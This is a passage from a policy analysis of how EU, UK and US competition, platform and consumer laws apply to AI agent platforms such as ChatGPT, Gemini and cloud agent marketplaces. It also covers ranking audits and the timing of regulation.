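Running 783 trials would cost less than €800, even if each cost €1. The larger expenses are specialist staff, record storage and a faithful copy of the system. Securities regulators' Consolidated Audit Trail shows how expensive a central database can become, so it makes sense for operators to keep their own logs and for auditors to sample them. Yearly experiments would be excessive for a volunteer registry, but Bouzoukas thinks even small marketplaces can keep the basic records.

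Choosing the auditor is harder than paying for one. The largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee, as Peers notes. A regulator could charge agent platforms a similar fee, appoint their auditors for fixed terms, and set the audit standard before the auditors begin. An operator that disliked its auditor's findings could then contest them, but it couldn't replace the auditor as X did.

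## Which present laws reach agent platforms

The laws that cover an operator determine whether anyone can make it submit to an audit or explain a ranking. The main EU, UK and US rules for digital companies were not designed for AI agents, so they often apply to an operator because of something else it owns. As of December 2026, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have quite different duties. Google has a phone operating system and a search engine as well as its assistant, Gemini. OpenAI has an assistant that hosts other companies' services, but no phone operating system. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the cloud services on which businesses build and coordinate their own agents.

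### Why agents fit the Digital Markets Act poorly

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to ten listed types of service. Search engines, intermediaries such as app stores, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants are on the list, but AI agents and models are not. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its listed service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission can also designate a service with fewer users after a market investigation.

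An assistant like ChatGPT resembles several of these types because it searches the web, connects hotels with travellers and can operate other software. Bostoen and Krämer (2025), in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, conclude that "virtual assistant" fits best. Legislators wrote the definition with voice assistants in mind, but it covers software that processes "demands, tasks or questions", which is broad enough to include agents. The choice matters because each type brings different duties.

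| If the Commission designated an agent as | No favouring its own services in rankings | Equal access for outside services and devices | Changeable default services | Sharing of search data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web browser | No | No | Yes | No |
| Operating system | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The ban on favouritism in rankings would help a hotel most, but the hotel would lose that protection if the Commission treated the agent as a browser or an operating system.

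Counting an agent's business users is also difficult. The Act's annex counts developers who make their apps accessible through a virtual assistant. A hotel with a ChatGPT plugin would count, but a guesthouse without one would not, even if ChatGPT read its website. If 4,000 European companies had plugins and ChatGPT recommended 200,000 others from their websites, ChatGPT would miss the threshold of 10,000 business users even though far more businesses depended on it. Bostoen and Krämer recommend that the Commission amend the annex, which it can do without a new law. They also want legislators to update the definition of a virtual assistant as agents begin to act on needs that users haven't expressed.

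Bostoen and Krämer distinguish two risks to competition. In foreclosure *of* agents, a company that controls something agents need, such as a phone's operating system, holds back rival agents. In foreclosure *by* agents, an agent has become the gateway to customers, and its owner steers them towards the owner's other services. They consider the first risk more immediate, and the Act already deals with it fairly well because Android, iOS and Windows are designated. The Act covers the second only if the Commission designates the agent.

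The report calls the Act "surprisingly ready for agentic AI" and proposes only modest changes, such as extending the duty to share search data to virtual assistants. Its supporters included Meta, Qualcomm, and the British and French communications regulators. The optimism about foreclosure by agents depends on a designation that the Commission hasn't made. Göhsl proposes widening the Act's list of services, which would clarify how it applies to agents but would need new legislation.

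### The April 2026 review

The Commission had a chance to propose such a change in its first review of the Act. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission received more than 450 contributions. Some respondents wanted generative AI added to the list, while others thought strict enforcement of the existing rules would be enough. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, called intervention premature.

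The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) found the Digital Markets Act fit for purpose and left the list unchanged. It listed seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, none of them a virtual assistant. The Commission said it would assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants, and that it might use competition law against new practices that the Act doesn't cover.

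Booking.com is one of the 23 services, so a guesthouse has rights against it under the Act. The guesthouse doesn't have those rights against ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT determines whether a traveller hears of the guesthouse or Booking.com.

The Commission had some reason for caution, since gatekeepers had been subject to the main duties for only two years. But reviews take place every three years, so the next is due in 2029, and shops may depend much more on agents by then. The Commission can designate an assistant sooner if it decides that the assistant fits an existing type.

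### Google's duties on Android

Because Android is designated, Google must give rival assistants the same access to the phone that Gemini has, even though Gemini itself is not designated. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android devices. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the binding measures the Commission adopted on 16 July 2026. The measures cover 11 features that let an assistant start, understand what the user is doing, act in other apps, or use the phone's computing resources.

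With these features, a traveller could wake ChatGPT by voice while the screen was off. The assistant could then find a flight number in an email, open a hotel's app in the background and reserve a room. Many of these abilities have been almost exclusive to Gemini. Google must now give rivals free access, including on other manufacturers' Android phones, even if they aren't the default assistant. When Google adds a new Gemini function within one of the 11 features, it must offer that function to rivals at the same time.

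Most of the measures take effect by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

Google may limit five sensitive features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google, and each application must be decided within four weeks. Google must publish draft terms by February 2027 and final terms by May. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this for returning to Google some discretion that the April draft had ruled out. One of the five features is acting inside other apps, which an agent needs to book anything, so strict or slow certification could undo much of the benefit. As with certified delegation, the effect depends heavily on who writes the standard, and Google will write the first draft. Some check is still reasonable for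 software that can operate a banking app.

The measures also affect whether an app can refuse an agent. Under "structured integration", the app and the user both choose which tasks to open to assistants. Under "screen automation", the assistant imitates a person using the app, and the European Commission mentions only the user's consent. An app that declined structured integration could therefore still face an assistant using screen automation, much as Amazon faced Perplexity's assistant.

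Under a separate decision, Google must share anonymised Google Search data with eligible competitors from January 2027, and chatbots that offer search can qualify, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This could help smaller assistants give better answers.

Google has challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court, arguing that they weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google also says Android is already open to other services, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports.

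All this protects Gemini's competitors more than the hotels that Gemini ranks. Google Search is designated, so the ban on favouritism should cover AI answers that form part of its results, and the Commission is monitoring how Google deploys them. A hotel may therefore be better protected on Google's search page than in the Gemini app.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated the AI assistant ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Act's extra duties for the largest services (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

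Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In many conversations, ChatGPT never searches the web, and the Commission hasn't decided whether to designate the chat function too. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to search. If they are wrong, an answer ChatGPT wrote without searching the web could be exempt from duties that would apply to the same answer after a search.

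Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have had a drawback, since platforms have a safe harbour that limits their liability for content that others supply (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). But the Act's complaint and dispute procedures apply to platforms, not search engines, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine gives a developer no right of appeal if OpenAI removes its plugin. OpenAI's Plugin Directory might qualify separately as a platform, since it publishes material from outside developers, but the designation doesn't settle this.

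OpenAI isn't a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that could change now that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, though OpenAI would have to meet a harder test than the one based on user numbers.

Some EU rules apply regardless of designation. Consumer law requires a company to disclose clearly when a seller has paid for a higher position in search results. In the routing example, this could apply to an operator that secretly promoted C because C had paid, but it wouldn't clearly apply to an operator that owned C. The Platform-to-Business Regulation's disclosure rules also remain in force while lawmakers consider repealing them. Competition law covers any dominant company, and regulators have used it against Meta over WhatsApp, but a regulator must first establish dominance.

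The Autorité de la concurrence also lists the AI Act, data protection law and the Data Act among the rules that may apply to agents. These mainly cover the safety of AI systems, personal data and access to data, and are less concerned with whether an assistant treats hotels fairly.

### Clouds that run businesses' agents

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services it has designated (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). They have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, says they must make data more portable and let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds.

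Neither AWS nor Azure met the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's preliminary case relied on their position as the two largest cloud providers in the EU. User counts are a poor measure of a cloud service's importance because the customers are often institutions rather than individuals. The decision shows that the Commission can designate an important service that falls below the thresholds, which could also help it regulate AI assistants.

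A right to switch may make it easier for a company that builds agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore or Microsoft Foundry to leave. It helps developers who sell agents through those clouds' marketplaces less, because it doesn't determine which agents the marketplaces display first. Salesforce, which also runs a marketplace for business agents, isn't a gatekeeper.

The Commission is still investigating whether the Act's duties suit cloud services and is due to report by May 2027. It could recommend new duties on matters such as bundling and connections between clouds.

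### The United Kingdom

Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity where it has substantial, entrenched market power and a strategically important position. The CMA can then write rules for that company. The Act suits agents better than the EU's fixed list of services does, because the CMA can define the activity to match the product.

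In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. The flexible system therefore left much the same gap as the EU's. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry had also recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status in cloud services.

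The CMA's report of 9 March 2026 examined current uses of agentic AI, how they might develop and how they could affect consumers, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The report created no new duties, but UK consumer law already applies to a company that misleads shoppers through software. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine such a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

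An earlier CMA case resembles the routing example. In 2019 Booking.com, Expedia and other hotel sites agreed to tell customers when the commission a hotel paid had affected its position in the results. A similar approach could work for ChatGPT or Gemini without designation. It would protect travellers from being misled but wouldn't give the guesthouse at the bottom of the list a right to a fair ranking. It would also do little for companies that buy agents through a cloud provider, because consumer law mainly protects individuals.

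### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Digital Markets Act. The Sherman Act prohibits a company from using exclusionary conduct to gain or keep a monopoly, but having a monopoly is not itself illegal. Even a monopolist may usually choose whom it deals with, so a plugin developer that OpenAI turned away would have a difficult case. The developer's chances would be better if OpenAI had ended an established, profitable relationship to damage a rival.

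The developer would also have to prove monopoly power, and American courts rarely find it in a company with less than half of a market. ChatGPT's share is below half by Sensor Tower's count but far above half by Graphite's count of sessions, so the outcome could depend on how the court measured the market.

Google has more specific duties because it lost an antitrust case. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute several products, including the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. The ruling helps rival assistants get onto phones, but it doesn't regulate how Gemini chooses a hotel for a user.

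The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by companies of any size. In 2020 the loan-comparison site LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it sold the best positions in rankings it had promised were objective. OpenAI told shoppers that its product rankings were impartial, so it could face a similar case if that were untrue. An operator that made no such promise would be harder to pursue, and the FTC would need evidence from inside the company.

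Congress has considered broader rules. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Senator Warner's pending bill on agents would not regulate most decisions about ranking merchants.

The state laws that apply to agent platforms mostly concern contracts and liability. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract without a person reviewing it. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent makes a wrong booking, for example, this makes it harder for the companies involved to blame the software, though a court must still decide which of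 them is responsible.

The table sets out the main differences between the three kinds of operator.

| Law | Google and Gemini | OpenAI and ChatGPT | Amazon and Microsoft clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | Covers Android and Search, but not Gemini as a separate service | Not designated | Designated, with compliance due in June 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest duties | Cover Google Search | Cover ChatGPT's search function from January 2027 | Don't cover cloud services |
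| UK strategic market status | Covers search and mobile platforms, without the Gemini assistant | Not designated | Not designated |
| UK consumer law | Bans misleading shoppers | Bans misleading shoppers | Gives business customers little protection |
| US antitrust law | Court order limits exclusive deals for Gemini | Requires proof of exclusionary conduct and monopoly power, or a dangerous chance of gaining it | Same as for OpenAI |
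| US consumer law | Bans deceptive claims about rankings | Bans deceptive claims about rankings | Of limited use in disputes over business contracts |

### What the French authority recommends

The Autorité de la concurrence would start by using these existing laws more fully. Its July 2026 opinion addresses four recommendations mainly to public authorities and the last two to companies:

1. Apply current rules in full. If new problems arise, try guidelines or talks with the companies before legislation, and legislate for the whole EU.
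2. Use competition law to watch large technology companies' stakes in rival agent makers, users' ability to choose an agent other than the default, and the factors that determine which services agents select or rank.
3. Keep distribution channels open. The Commission should consider designating marketplaces for AI models and, if it does, ensure fair access and visibility for the developers of models and agents.
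4. Help users compare agents through public education, consumer enforcement, technical experiments and closer cooperation between regulators.
5. Make agents work with other companies' services, document the connections properly, and let users move to another agent without losing significant data or functions.
6. Develop open standards without excessive control by a dominant company.

The second recommendation comes closest to addressing the routing problem because it asks authorities to examine how agents choose, but it neither gives them a new power to obtain routing records nor requires companies to keep any. The third could fill part of the gap for cloud marketplaces. The fifth would make it easier for customers to leave, but it relies on companies to help them do so, and a company with a large lead has little reason to help.

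The authority's preference for guidelines makes sense while products change quickly, but guidelines can only explain how existing legal duties apply to agents. An operator that the Digital Markets Act doesn't cover can ignore guidance on how gatekeepers should rank their suppliers.

### Whether to act before markets tip

The Google Shopping case is the best argument for acting early. The European Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and fined it in 2017, but the EU's highest court didn't uphold the decision until 2024. By then many of the affected businesses had lost years of traffic. If one assistant becomes the usual way to shop, its operator will have more data and more dependent suppliers, and a later fine won't easily restore competition.

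The International Center for Law & Economics warns against carrying old rules over to AI. OpenAI's record partly supports this warning, because detailed rules for its 2023 plugin store would soon have been obsolete. Claude's growing share also shows that competition continues. Some rules do seem to last better than others. In the Digital Markets Act, the broad definition of a virtual assistant still works for agents, but the narrow method of counting business users doesn't.

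Whether to act early also depends on how quickly authorities could act later. Suppose a strict rule on ranking would cost 20 over ten years, and an assistant that became dominant and steered its users would cause harm of 10 a year. Over the seven years that the Google Shopping case took to reach a decision, the harm would total 70. If the rule prevented half of that, it would save 35, so acting early would be worthwhile if the chance of such dominance and steering were above 20/35, or 57 per cent.

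A duty to keep routing records might cost only 2 and prevent a tenth of the harm, or 7. It would be worthwhile if the chance of steering were above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If authorities could stop the steering within eight months, the total harm would be about 6.7, so the strict rule would cost more than it saved even if steering were certain. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cheap duty needs less evidence to justify it than an expensive one, and why faster enforcement weakens the case for early rules.

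The Commission could act against Meta within about eight months partly because Meta's ban was public. If an operator quietly sends fewer travellers to a hotel, the authorities have no public announcement to start from. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable only if somebody can collect it, so record-keeping and auditor access are the strongest candidates for early action. Banning operators from ranking their own services first would need more evidence, because it could also prevent useful integration.

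The two kinds of foreclosure also call for action at different times. Google controls Android and had reserved important features for Gemini, so opening those features addresses power it already has. Foreclosure by an assistant is still mostly a risk, and Bostoen and Krämer see no need for new duties against it yet, as long as agents can be designated as virtual assistants.

Even that designation would take time. The Commission opened its cloud investigations in November 2025, and the duties will apply to Amazon and Microsoft in June 2027, almost 19 months later. If it opened a similar investigation of an AI assistant in January 2027 and the process took as long, the assistant's operator would not have to comply until the summer of 2028.
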